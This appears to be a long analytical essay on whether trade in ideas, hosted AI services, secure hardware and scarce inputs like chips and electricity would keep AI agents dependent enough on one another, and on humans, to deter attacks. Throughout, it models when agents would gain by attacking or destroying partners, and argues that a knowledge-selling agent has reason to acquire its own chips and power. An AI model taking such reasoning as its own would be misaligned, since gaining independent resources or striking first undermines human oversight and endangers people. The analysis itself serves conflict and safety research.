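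Two of Taylor's assumptions make the gain from trade look bigger than AI agents could expect. First, his inventors hold patents that never expire and that both countries respect, so a larger market earns them more money. Agents without courts would face the resale problem. Second, countries in his model that do not trade never learn anything from each other. If ideas leak, part of the lost growth becomes a fixed delay, which is a much smaller loss.

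### Rivals who help each other

Some competing firms have exchanged ideas for years without contracts. Steel minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces instead of making steel from iron ore, are the best-known case. Von Hippel (1988), in *Cooperation Between Rivals*, reports interviews with managers at eleven American firms. Ten of the firms traded know-how they regarded as their own, sometimes with direct competitors. An engineer with a problem would call someone at another firm whom he had met at a conference. Some firms trained their competitors' workers for free, or sent staff to help set up unfamiliar equipment.

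The firms kept no accounts, but they expected something back. Managers at Bayou Steel and Chaparral, two of the ten firms, said the exchange had to be reciprocal. The eleventh firm, Quanex, refused to trade because it thought it had nothing to learn from the others. Von Hippel had added it to his sample because other firms called it an exception. He could not check the managers' descriptions of their own conduct, but the descriptions agreed in detail.

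Von Hippel explains the exchange as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. An idea is worth R to each firm when both have it, and R + ΔR to a firm that has it alone. Suppose R is 10, ΔR is 6, and each firm has one new idea per round. If they swap, each has two shared ideas, worth 20. If neither shares, each has one exclusive idea, worth 16. A firm that learns its rival's idea without sharing its own gets 26, and its rival gets 10.

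Swapping beats secrecy if R is greater than ΔR. For the swapping to last, the firms must also care enough about later rounds. If a firm that is cheated once never shares again, honest exchange pays when

d·R ≥ ΔR

where d is the discount factor per round. In the example, d must be at least 0.6. That is a far weaker requirement than the 0.9994 in Salib and Goldstein's game, because a firm that keeps one idea to itself gains so little compared with an agent that wins a war.

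The same figures show how small the resulting dependence can be. If the exchange ended, each firm would lose 4 a round rather than 10, because it would regain exclusive use of its own ideas. With a discount factor of 0.99, the whole future of the exchange is therefore worth 400 to each firm.

Like the holders of the manufacturing method in Nakayama's model, each firm would also gain if its rival disappeared, because every idea they had exchanged would then be worth 6 more to it. They share two ideas per round, so after 34 rounds this gain would reach 408, more than the 400 that the exchange is worth. The gain stays below 400 if ideas lose more than about 3% of their value per round. Obsolescence therefore makes peace safer between competitors, although it slightly weakens dependence between partners that do not compete.

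Firms share most freely when an idea gives them little advantage, and von Hippel thinks most know-how is like this. In one of his examples, an aerospace engineer had trouble making a part precisely enough from a new composite material, and a colleague at a rival firm told him which mould design and temperatures to use. Without this help, the engineer's firm could have kept scrapping bad parts or worked out the answer itself. Because a competent firm can do without such tips, they are easy to give away and create little dependence, though many of them together can lower costs considerably.

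Aerospace engineers also told von Hippel's team that they stop sharing relevant know-how when their firms are about to compete for an important government contract, and start again once someone has won it. A rival has no time to work out the answer itself before the deadline, so ΔR temporarily rises above R. AI agents that saw a conflict coming would probably also stop sharing ideas. The exchange would then have ended before either agent decided whether to attack, so the prospect of losing it could no longer deter them unless they expected it to resume.

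### When ideas build on each other

An engineer can usually test a tip straight away, but honesty is harder to sustain when nobody can tell a false idea from a true one until much later. A firm that competes with its partner then has a strong incentive to lie, because the partner ends up worse informed and keeps telling the truth. Economists have found that honest exchange can survive if each idea builds on the last, because a partner who receives a false idea has nothing real to build on and so can't send back the next one.

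Suppose a firm competes with its partner for a share θ of its customers. From those customers it profits from an idea only as long as the partner lacks it. A new idea is worth w to the firm if it keeps quiet, which ends the exchange. If it tells the partner, the idea is worth only (1 − θ)w, but the partner then has a chance p of finding a sequel, which is worth β times as much as the idea before it. The firm may find a sequel to that, and so on. Telling is therefore worth

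(1 − θ)w(1 + pβ + p²β² + …) = (1 − θ)w/(1 − pβ)

This is at least w if

pβ ≥ θ

If there is an 80% chance of a sequel and each sequel is worth 90% as much as the last, the two firms can be honest with each other while competing for up to 72% of their customers.

Partners of this kind also have less reason to pass on what they know. Suppose firms are in a row and each competes with each neighbour for a fifth of its customers, with p at 0.5 and β at 0.9. A firm that has built up one or two ideas with one neighbour will share them with the next, but a firm with three or more will not, because it would have to give them all away at once in the hope of getting one back. The most developed ideas therefore stay between two firms. Neither can easily find another partner who knows as much, whereas under resale every buyer becomes another supplier.

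But an honest conversation can still be worth very little to either side. With these numbers, a conversation produces two ideas on average, and all the ideas still to come are together worth only about two-thirds of the one the firm has just had. The conversation would need a very high chance of continuing at every step, and each new idea would need to be worth almost as much as the last, to restrain an agent that could gain a great deal by attacking.

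### How long it takes to catch up

The catch-up lag is the hardest part of the formula to measure. In a 1985 study of 100 American firms, Mansfield found that rivals generally learned the details of a new product or process within about a year. They learned of a firm's decision to develop one within 12 to 18 months, so they sometimes heard about a project before it was finished.

Mansfield took this to be leakage, which hurts the innovator. Von Hippel suggests that some of it may have been trade like the trade he saw in steel. If so, a firm shut out by its rivals would have had to wait longer than a year, because the others learned so quickly partly through an exchange it could no longer join.

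Studies of citations find longer lags. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* finds that firms most often take 3.3 years to cite one another's science and 4.8 years to cite one another's technology. A lag of 4.8 years would raise the loss in the example to about 3,400. But a firm may learn of an idea, and even use it, long before citing it.

For AI, the most common measure compares open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, whose developers sell only access. If a seller of closed models cut off an agent, the agent could switch to the best open-weight model, so the gap between open-weight and closed models is a rough guide to the agent's catch-up lag.

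In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These lags grow until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

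In cybersecurity the lag seems longer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, Barry finds that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scores about as well as closed models did six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, a few months before. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts that model four months behind on short tasks that test a single skill, and just under seven months behind on simulated attacks with many steps.

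The measured lag also depends on the test. *how far behind are open models*, which compares models on 17 benchmarks, finds that open-weight models lag by four to six months on tests with public questions, but by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. It suggests that developers of open-weight models train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, and that the lag on real work is probably larger still. But it warns that faulty hosting by outside companies may make open-weight models look worse on private tests than they are.

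The table puts these lags into the formula, again with four ideas a year worth 10 each and a discount rate of 5%.

| Source | What it covers | Lag | Loss from a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mansfield | Details of new industrial products and processes | About 12 months | 780 |
| Raschka | General ability of the best open-weight model | About 3 months | 199 |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | 264 to 460 |
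| Barry | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | 395 to 460 |
| *how far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | 525 to 653 |

On all of these measures, AI developers catch up faster than Mansfield's firms learned each other's secrets. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives a longer lag, saying that open models have always been 6 to 18 months behind.

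The sources also disagree about whether open models are catching up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, whereas AISI found that the lag in cybersecurity had narrowed from the six to ten months it measured for most of 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind in the length of task they can complete, but that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up within a year. However, Mozilla advocates open models, and *how far behind are open models* finds that the gap has been growing since January 2025.

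### What these lags leave out

Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. An agent that gets ideas directly from a leading laboratory could have them before any public release, so it would fall further behind after a break than his figures suggest.

The measurements also cover only the gaps that open-weight models have already closed. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded, and AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will match those jumps. The lag has been four months up to now, but the wait for the next important idea could be much longer.

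Other omissions make the lags look too long. A model's score depends on chips and data as well as ideas. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% in China. A Chinese developer could know everything its American competitors know and still release an equally good model months later. In that case, part of the lag comes from a shortage of computing power, which is a rival good, and losing a partner who sold only ideas would not lengthen that part.

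Downloading a model also doesn't teach an agent how to make one. Mozilla found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it examined included the recipe for the training data. A cut-off agent could use the downloaded model at once but would need longer to work out how to build the next one. If the model's developers then stopped publishing weights, the agent would have no free substitute.

The most serious problem for a theory of peace is that all these measurements come from a world in which the leader is still at work. Followers can read its papers, hire its staff, study its products and learn from its models' outputs. They also know which problems can be solved, because the leader has solved them. An agent that destroyed its partner would lose this help too, and might then find the partner's ideas much more slowly or never, which would bring back the losses of 8,000 or 16,000. A short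 measured lag therefore shows that an agent could stop buying from its partner without losing much, but how much it would lose by destroying the partner depends on how well it does research with no one to follow.

That distinction protects leaders more than followers. An agent that is behind in every field may have good reason to keep a leader alive, even if it could do without the leader's friendship, but the leader loses no ideas when a follower disappears. Trade in ideas restrains both sides only if each is ahead of the other in something, or if one pays the other enough that losing the payments would matter.

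### If AI agents do the research

Automated research could raise n, because AI agents would find more ideas per year. It could also shorten L, because an agent that lost its partner could put more copies of itself to work on the ideas it was missing. When lags are short, dependence varies with nL, the number of ideas by which a cut-off agent falls behind. The table changes n and L separately, with v still at 10 and r at 5%.

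| | Ideas per year (n) | Catch-up lag (L) | Loss from a break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 1 year | 780 |
| Discovery and catching up both 10 times faster | 40 | 5 weeks | 798 |
| Only discovery 10 times faster | 40 | 1 year | 7,803 |
| Discovery 10 times faster, catching up 100 times faster | 40 | 4 days | 80 |

If everything speeds up equally, dependence hardly changes. The agent gets ideas ten times as often and makes up for a missing one ten times as fast, so it is still about four ideas behind. A steady lag in months may therefore hide a growing dependence. If the leader makes faster progress than it used to, a follower that is still four months behind has more ideas to catch up on than before. (The ideas may also become less important as they become more numerous. Forty ideas worth 1 a year each would create no more dependence than four worth 10.)

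Discovery might speed up more than catching up if catching up is delayed by something other than research. An agent that knows a new alloy exists may have to build a furnace before it can make any, and more copies of the agent would not finish the furnace much sooner. Limited computing power could have the same effect. An agent that had to reproduce its partner's work would have to buy more chips for the extra research or divert them from its own projects.

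Evidence also suggests that AI shortens the lag by working backwards from hints. A published fix for a software security flaw reveals something about the flaw. Epoch AI gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Bogaart and colleagues report that the model built working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Inferring a flaw from its fix is easier than finding a new alloy, but the same skill should help an agent work out other ideas from a product, a demonstration or a partial description. If such hints are usually enough, automation would reduce agents' dependence on one another even while producing many more ideas.

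Similar agents might not need hints. Two copies of one model, with the same data and similar chips, would probably have many of the same ideas at about the same time if they worked on the same problems. They could divide research between them for convenience, but either could end the arrangement. Each would then have to spend more on research, and that extra spending is roughly the measure of its dependence on the other. Agents with different data, instruments or training could remain dependent on each other for longer if they did not exchange those as well.

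An agent deciding whether to attack today will also consider how long it would keep needing its partner. Suppose it would now take a year to catch up on each idea, but expects that in five years its own research will be good enough to find everything it has missed and to keep up from then on. It would lose 157 from a break today instead of 780, although the partner is just as useful this year.

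## Selling the use of knowledge without handing over a copy

If a partner sells copies of its ideas, an agent that could soon work out those ideas itself has little to lose by breaking with that partner. But the partner could instead keep its ideas and sell only what they produce, as the battery and sensor makers did while they still needed each other's parts. AI agents have ways to keep a method private that manufacturers don't, and they also have new ways to sell a copy safely. Both protect the seller from buyers who don't pay, but they affect dependence very differently because only the second leaves the buyer with a copy.

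### Agents that look and forget

The disclosure paradox would not arise if buyers could forget what they had seen. People cannot forget on request, but a language model keeps nothing from a conversation unless someone saves the text or trains the model on it. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) presents a simulated marketplace that relies on this fact.

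Each buyer gives an agent a question and a budget, and the agent posts the question on a public board. Sellers' agents reply with passages that might answer it, each in full and with a price. The buyer's agent reads the passages and pays for the ones it wants, and the marketplace erases the rest from the agent's memory. The agent can then ask follow-up questions based on what it has bought, before writing an answer using only the passages it paid for.

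Agents running on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 bought passages from 725 research papers about language models. In one test, an agent could buy any of three passages, one of which was certain to answer its question. When agents could read the passages before buying, instead of only the titles, GPT-4 bought the right passage and nothing else about 17% more often, Llama 2 about 18% and GPT-3.5 about 5%. In another test, Llama 2 agents spent up to $200 of play money on each question, and GPT-4 judged the answers. Agents that could read before buying gave better answers for the same spending. When agents could not read first, their answers stopped improving after about $50.

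The agents also made some odd purchases. GPT-3.5 often bought two rewordings of the same passage, but did so less when it first wrote a debate between a character who wanted the best information and one who objected to the cost. Llama 2 tended to avoid cheap passages, perhaps because it treated a low price as a sign of poor quality. Today's models probably make better purchases, but making sure that agents forget is a harder problem.

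In the simulation, the marketplace controls the agents' memories. A real seller would have to trust whoever ran the buyer's agent not to save a copy. Information can leak even if the agent forgets everything it read. Suppose a mining company sends an agent to inspect a geological survey, with orders to buy it only if it shows copper. If the agent comes back without the survey, the company has learned, without paying, that there is probably no copper.

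### Bargaining inside secure hardware

A trusted execution environment is hardware that runs a program while hiding the program's data even from the machine's operator. It can also produce an attestation, which is a signed proof of what program it is running. In *NDAI Agreements*, Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) propose using such hardware to guarantee that an agent forgets. For the inventor and the manufacturer, a deal would go like this:

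1. Each side loads an agent into the secure environment. If either refuses, they are back in the original paradox.
2. The inventor gives her agent the idea, and the manufacturer gives its agent a budget.
3. The inventor's agent shows the idea to the manufacturer's agent, and the two bargain over a price.
4. If both agents accept, the program releases the idea to the manufacturer and the payment to the inventor together.
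5. If either agent declines or time runs out, the program deletes everything.

The idea was worth 100 to the manufacturer, and the inventor could earn 30 by using it secretly. If the agents split the gain of 70 equally, the manufacturer pays the inventor 65, and each is 35 better off than without a deal.

The manufacturer can gain even if its agent negotiates imperfectly, and a spending limit lets it tolerate larger errors. Suppose ideas are equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100, and the manufacturer's agent is supposed to pay 60% of an idea's value but makes random errors. The inventor's agent rejects any offer that is too low, so only the overpayments go through. By the formulas of Stephenson and colleagues, errors of up to 40 in either direction would wipe out the manufacturer's average gain if its agent had no spending limit. With a budget of 60, the manufacturer would still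 gain on average until the errors reached 60.

A seller could instead use a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a claim is true without revealing anything else. But the buyer has to know which claims to ask about. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who receives proof that something can lift 10,000 pounds on very little petrol, pays for it, and finds he has bought an elephant instead of a forklift. An agent that can examine the whole idea avoids this mistake.

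Secure hardware sometimes fails, and the companies that run it could steal what it holds. Stephenson and colleagues therefore suggest spreading an encrypted idea over several providers, for example so that any three of five can reconstruct it but two cannot. They estimate that three providers who stole an idea together would have a 4.4% chance of being caught, and that each would lose future profits from secure computing worth about $7.5 billion if they were. On these figures, which they admit are somewhat ad hoc, theft becomes worthwhile when an idea is worth more than about $1 billion, by the same reasoning as the condition for peace.

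The secure environment solves the payment problem, but after a successful deal the manufacturer has its own copy and would lose nothing if the inventor disappeared the next day. Secure payment could still help keep the peace indirectly, because an inventor who expects to be paid will go on offering new ideas.

### Whether agents believe the hardware

An inventor's agent that knows it is in a secure environment has no reason to hold anything back. A language model cannot sense what machine it is running on, so it must rely on the text it receives. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested how ten models respond to different kinds of evidence about their environment. Each model played the inventor's agent and replied to a buyer's inquiry about an invention. The researchers ran each combination of model, invention and evidence five times, using ten inventions and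 four kinds of evidence, for 2,000 replies in all. Another model scored each reply from 0 (disclosed nothing) to 1 (disclosed everything).

| Evidence the agent received | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| A statement that it is not in a secure environment | 0.303 |
| A statement that it is in one | 0.445 |
| The same statement, and an attestation check that passes | 0.468 |
| The same statement, and an attestation check that fails | 0.091 |

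In theory, the score in the third row should be close to 1. Instead, the agents disclosed less than half, and almost no more after a passed check than after a bare statement, which anyone could make. Individual models varied widely around these averages. After a passed check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised its disclosure from 0.24 to 0.64, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered it from 0.57 to 0.16. All ten models disclosed less after a failed check, so they responded much more consistently to signs of danger than to signs of safety.

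The agents were not in a real secure environment, and the attestations were simulated. In a real one, nobody outside could have read the replies to score them. Bottazzi and Park also assume that an agent discloses more because it judges disclosure to be safer, although a model may have other reasons for withholding an invention. But they had seen a similar problem in an earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, where agents that could negotiate in a secure environment formed fewer and weaker alliances than agents that could not. Newer models may behave differently. An inventor could also avoid the problem by having an ordinary program check the attestation before loading the idea, and by telling her agent to disclose everything.

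### Selling answers instead of the method

With hosted use, the seller runs the knowledge on its own machines and sells only the results. The developers of closed AI models sell access this way and often meter it, charging for each use. A buyer can judge the first few answers without seeing how the seller produces them. If the buyer pays for one answer at a time, neither side can cheat the other out of more than the price of one answer, so they have little need for a court.

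Suppose that a method would add 40 a year to the buyer's income forever, and that both sides discount the future at 5% a year. The method is then worth 800 to the buyer. The seller could sell a copy for 400, or host the method and charge 20 a year. Leaving aside the cost of running the machines, the two arrangements compare as follows:

| | Copy sold for 400 | Hosted use at 20 a year |
|---|---|---|
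| Buyer's gain after paying | 400 | 400 |
| Seller's revenue | 400 | 400 |
| Buyer's loss if the seller disappears | 0 | 400 |
| Seller's loss if the buyer disappears | 0 | 400 |

Both sides earn the same either way, but only with hosted use does either have anything to lose by a break.

The seller may lose much less than the table shows when a customer disappears. Machine time sold to one customer can't also be sold to another, even though the method can, so a seller whose machines are always busy has to turn some customers away. If it lost one customer, it could sell the time to the next in line at the same price. Hosted use would then give the buyer a reason not to attack the seller, but would do little to deter the seller from attacking the buyer. Two agents would restrain each other better if each hosted something that the other needed.

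Hosting also protects the method but not the answers, so the buyer needs the seller again only when it has a new question. A hospital that needs a diagnosis for every patient would therefore depend on a hosted model for much longer than a builder who needs one bridge design.

Hosted use also requires the buyer to describe its problem to the seller, so a rival seller learns what the buyer is working on. The buyer may therefore keep its most important questions to itself, although these could be the ones where it would depend most on the seller. The seller could reassure the buyer by running the method in a trusted execution environment that hides the questions from the seller as well.

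### Programs that cannot be copied

Quantum physics might one day let a buyer run a program on its own machine without being able to copy it. Anyone can copy a file on an ordinary computer, even an encrypted one, but no machine can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. Cryptographers have therefore proposed encoding a program in such a state, which would make the program a rival good.

Quantum copy protection would stop buyers from becoming competing sellers, but it would not necessarily make them depend on the original seller, because a buyer could keep running its single copy after the seller had gone. For the dependence to last, the quantum state would have to wear out, or the buyer would have to return it at the end of a lease. Quantum copy protection is still theoretical, partly because it requires quantum computers that can store such states reliably. It also cannot protect a program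 if the buyer can work out everything the program does from its outputs.

### What the answers teach

Hosted models have a similar weakness, because a buyer can use a model's answers to train another model. Developers call this distillation and often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese competitors, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models without permission, using more than 16 million exchanges collected through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said distillation can give a competitor powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and cost of developing them independently.

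In June, Anthropic told American senators that Alibaba had run nearly 29 million exchanges since April, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) gives larger figures, which cover periods of different lengths. The daily averages in the table assume that the campaigns by Alibaba and Moonshot lasted all three months.

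| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Other American developers have the same complaint. OpenAI told Congress in February that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on the work of American laboratories, according to the Taipei Times (2026). AIAIAI.FYI's *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026) repeats what it labels a rumour that Chinese developers are now targeting Google's newest models. The American government supports the developers. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting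 Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which describes distillation as the core of six Chinese firms' development strategy and concludes that it makes development cheaper and significantly faster.

In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quote a Chinese expert, Tian Feng, who replies that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic wants to hold back its competitors. Neither side is neutral, since Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and favours tighter export controls on chips, and Tian used to run a research institute at SenseTime, another company that Anthropic accuses. The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much an imitator learned. Anthropic says only that, in its own research, distillation brought significant gains with fewer exchanges than these companies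 collected.

How much a buyer can learn depends on what it buys. The owner of a fast factoring program could sell answers for years without giving away the method. A buyer can make its own examples of factored numbers by multiplying primes together, so it learns little from the seller's answers except that fast factoring is possible. Selling the use of a model that writes software gives away more, because every good answer is an example of what an imitator wants its own model to do.

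How long the dependence lasts also depends on how much the buyer buys. If an imitation required 10 million answers, a customer who bought 10,000 a year would need a thousand years to collect them, while one who bought 10 million a year would need only one. Hosted use therefore creates the most lasting dependence among small buyers, though they could collect answers faster by pooling them, since answers are as easy to copy as any other text. An agent large enough to consider attacking the seller may well buy enough answers to imitate it.

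Sellers can make imitation harder. Anthropic blocks suspicious requests and bans the accounts behind them, and its models now show only a summary of their reasoning. Anthropic reports that safeguards led Zhipu to give up trying to learn cybersecurity skills from Anthropic's best generally available model and turn to other American models that Zhipu thought were less well protected. One seller's secrecy is therefore worth less if a competitor with similar knowledge is careless. Safeguards can also drive away honest customers. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against making their products easy to use.

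An imitator still depends on the original developer's continued progress. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was collecting answers, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, according to Anthropic. Such an imitator would be worse off if the developer disappeared, but the developer would be better off without the imitator.

### Preparing for a cut-off

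The seller of a hosted method can stop supplying it at any time, and a buyer that expects this has a reason to build a substitute. Suppose the buyer in the earlier example could train an imitation on the seller's answers for 200, and the imitation would add 15 a year to its income instead of 40. The buyer would have to train it while it still has access to the seller's method.

If the seller keeps supplying, the imitation helps the buyer bargain for a lower price. The original now earns the buyer only 25 a year more than the imitation would, and splitting that gain equally lowers the price from 20 a year to 12.5, a saving worth 150. If the seller cuts the buyer off, the imitation earns the buyer 15 a year instead of nothing, which is worth 300. So the buyer should make the imitation only if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is more than one in three.

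With the imitation in place, each side would lose 250 from a break instead of 400. Threatening to cut off supply can therefore weaken the dependence that made the threat effective, even if the seller never carries it out.

A seller can't deter copying by threatening to cut off a buyer it already refuses to serve. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, citing national security. A Chinese developer that copies Claude therefore has no legitimate access to lose, though Anthropic can close the accounts it uses. If Anthropic did sell there, it could threaten to stop, but customers could openly collect Claude's answers until it stopped.

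### Who controls the supply

Buyers do not always know whom they depend on. Anthropic reports that over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and passed off Claude's answers as those of its own model, Kimi. Without knowing it, the customers were also relying on Anthropic, which had not agreed to serve them, although Moonshot could presumably have switched them back to Kimi.

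Secure hardware creates a longer-lasting version of this problem. A seller without enough machines could send the buyer an encrypted program that runs only inside a trusted execution environment. If the program needed a new key every month, the seller could still cut off supply by withholding the key. But the buyer would have the chip in its own building. Stephenson and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes extract secrets from such hardware, and recommend extra protection against anyone with physical access to it.

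Both sides would also depend on the company that made the chip, because an attestation is convincing only if its signature traces back to a key the chip maker controls. A dishonest maker could vouch for a program that secretly copied all the data it received. A maker could also stop trade between sellers and a particular customer by refusing to vouch for that customer's chips, since the sellers would then have no safe way to send their programs.

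An agent has the most reason not to attack a party it cannot replace. Suppose that agents A and B trade programs with each other and with other agents, and that chips from one maker protect all these programs. If A attacked the maker, it could lose all its trade in programs, but if it attacked B, it would lose only its trade with B. The maker could protect B by threatening to stop vouching for the chips of any agent that attacks another. B's safety would then depend more on whether the maker would carry out this threat, even against a large customer, than on what B sells to A.

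Agents could limit the chip maker's power by using chips from several companies, but making theft harder would also make the trade easier to block. If any three of five companies can unlock a program together, the trade can continue when two refuse to take part, but three could conspire to steal the program. Requiring all five would prevent theft unless they all conspired, but it would also let any one of them stop the trade.

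## Goods that cannot be copied: compute, energy, materials and place

Agents that trade encrypted programs can come to depend on a chip maker because chips, unlike programs, can't be downloaded. Even an agent with free access to every idea would need chips, electricity and materials to use those ideas. Agents may therefore not trade mainly in information. If they keep buying physical goods from sellers they can't easily replace, they could stay dependent on one another after copying has ended their need for each other's ideas.

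### What stays scarce when knowledge is free

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) lists energy, land, minerals and computing infrastructure among the things that may remain scarce once AI can do most intellectual work. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes how agents might trade such things. A robot can be in only one place at a time, so an agent that needs a job done across town may pay a robot near the job for its time and energy. An agent doing research may have to pay for materials or to use another organisation's equipment. If two assistants want the same hotel room on the same night, one may pay the other to give it up.

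But a rival good does not always create lasting dependence. Copper wire can last for decades, so a buyer that has enough of it may not need the seller again for a long time. What matters is how soon the buyer has to come back:

| Input | What the buyer still has after using it | When it has to buy again |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Nothing | At once |
| Chip-hours | The results of the computation | For the next computation |
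| Reserved time on a model | The answers | For the next question |
| Time on a sensor | A record of the readings | When conditions change |
| Copper and other minerals | The machine that contains them | When the machine wears out or the buyer expands |
| A site | The site, if it bought rather than rented | When the lease ends, if it rented |

How the parties trade an input affects how much dependence it creates. An agent that rents chips by the hour needs their owner for every hour of use, while one that buys them needs the maker again only when they wear out or fall too far behind newer ones.

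Sensors and models combine rival and nonrival goods. Anyone can copy a sensor's readings, but they go out of date. In one of Tomašev and colleagues' examples, an agent sells information about where robots are. A robot that bought this information at noon would need to buy an update by one o'clock, so the trade could continue indefinitely.

A model's weights are also easy to copy, but running them takes machine time, which cannot be copied. *TokenBank* (2026), a proposal for financial contracts in AI services, points out that an agent may know it will need a lot of inference (running a trained model) next month without knowing what this will cost. The agent could reserve the time at a fixed price. The contract would protect it from a price rise but tie it to one provider until the contract ended.

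### How free knowledge can make other things dearer

Ruan notes that the price of an abundant digital good may fall towards zero, even if its benefits are immense, while a scarce input sells for a high price. The example of the battery and sensor makers shows how one can cause the other.

Agent A had 12 machine-hours a day and, working alone, needed 4 of them to make a battery and a sensor. Suppose each pair also takes a kilogram of copper, and A can buy 5 kilograms a day. With its old methods, A makes 3 pairs a day and has 2 kilograms left over. After copying B's sensor method, it needs only 2 hours per pair. Its machines could now make 6 pairs a day, but it has enough copper for only 5.

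An extra kilogram of copper used to be worth nothing to A, and is now worth one pair. If the copper supply stopped, A would lose 5 pairs a day instead of 3, before counting what it pays for the copper. Copying the method has ended A's need for B's sensors but made A more dependent on the copper supplier.

However, the method has made A's machines less valuable. They now stand idle for 2 hours a day, so an extra machine-hour is worth nothing. Better knowledge raises the value of whichever input runs out first and can lower the value of the others.

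Demand matters too. Suppose that a new algorithm multiplies the output of each chip-hour by z, while the number of chips stays the same. If buyers take k% more output for every 1% fall in its price, they will buy the extra output only at z^(−1/k) times the old price. Each chip-hour then earns

z × z^(−1/k) = z^(1 − 1/k)

times as much as before. If k is 2, an algorithm that doubles output makes a chip-hour 41% more valuable. If k is 0.5, it halves the value of a chip-hour, because buyers soon have all the output they want. AI agents that can always put another copy of themselves to useful work would probably want much more computing when it became more productive, which would push up the value of chips.

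A buyer of a valuable input depends on a particular seller only if no other seller can supply it. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), several AI laboratories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, buy computing from cloud companies instead of owning large data centres. A laboratory that lost its cloud provider would keep its weights but have fewer machines to run them on.

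A shortage of machines makes the buyer more dependent and the seller less so. If other providers had spare machines, the laboratory could move its work within weeks or months. During a shortage, it might have to wait for someone to build a new data centre, while other customers would be waiting to rent the machines it had left.

### A vaccine design for computing power

Salib and Goldstein give the example of an AI that designs a vaccine for humans, which can be copied, in return for computing time, which cannot.

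Suppose that the vaccine design is worth 25 a year to the humans for as long as they have it. The computing time costs them 10 a year to provide and is worth 30 a year to the AI. At a discount rate of 5%, an income of 1 a year forever is worth 20 today. If the humans promise computing time every year in return for the design, they expect to gain 500 and give up 200, while the AI expects to gain 600. (For simplicity, the AI's work on the design costs it nothing.)

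Once the AI has handed over the design, the humans would save 200 by cutting off the computing time, and the AI would lose 600. Without a court to enforce the deal, the humans could demand a second design in return for the computing time they had already promised, and the AI would do better to supply it than to lose the 600.

Either of two changes to the bargain would make the sides more equal. The humans could trade chips instead of chip-hours, handing over enough at the start for all the work the AI wants to do. Or the vaccine could be for a virus that changes so fast that the humans need a new design every year, as with influenza.

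| Bargain | Humans' loss if trade ends | AI's loss if trade ends |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting design for yearly computing time | None (they save 200) | 600 |
| Lasting design for chips delivered at once | 0 | 0 |
| New design every year for yearly computing time | 300 | 600 |

In the second bargain, the two sides are equal because neither has anything to lose, at least if the AI has its own electricity and its chips keep working. Only the third bargain gives both sides a reason to continue.

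In the first bargain, fear of losing trade restrains the AI but not the humans. This imbalance can endanger the humans, because an AI that distrusts them may strike first. Two AI agents could end up in the same position if one sold algorithms and the other sold electricity.

An agent that supports itself by selling knowledge therefore has good reason to acquire its own chips and power supply. Each step toward doing so would make it less vulnerable to being cut off by its supplier and reduce what it would lose by attacking that supplier.

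### Skills that people cannot write down

Human knowledge is often harder to copy than a vaccine design. Tacit knowledge is skill that is hard to write down, such as an engineer's ability to tell from a machine's sound that it is about to fail. A company that buys only the drawings for a factory may be unable to make the factory work.

Teece (1977), in *Technology transfer by multinational firms*, measured how hard it was to move manufacturing know-how between plants in different countries by the value of all the resources needed for the transfer to succeed. If know-how consisted only of documents, transferring it would cost little more than sending them. Companies are more likely to keep a technology within their wholly owned subsidiaries when it is hard to write down or teach.

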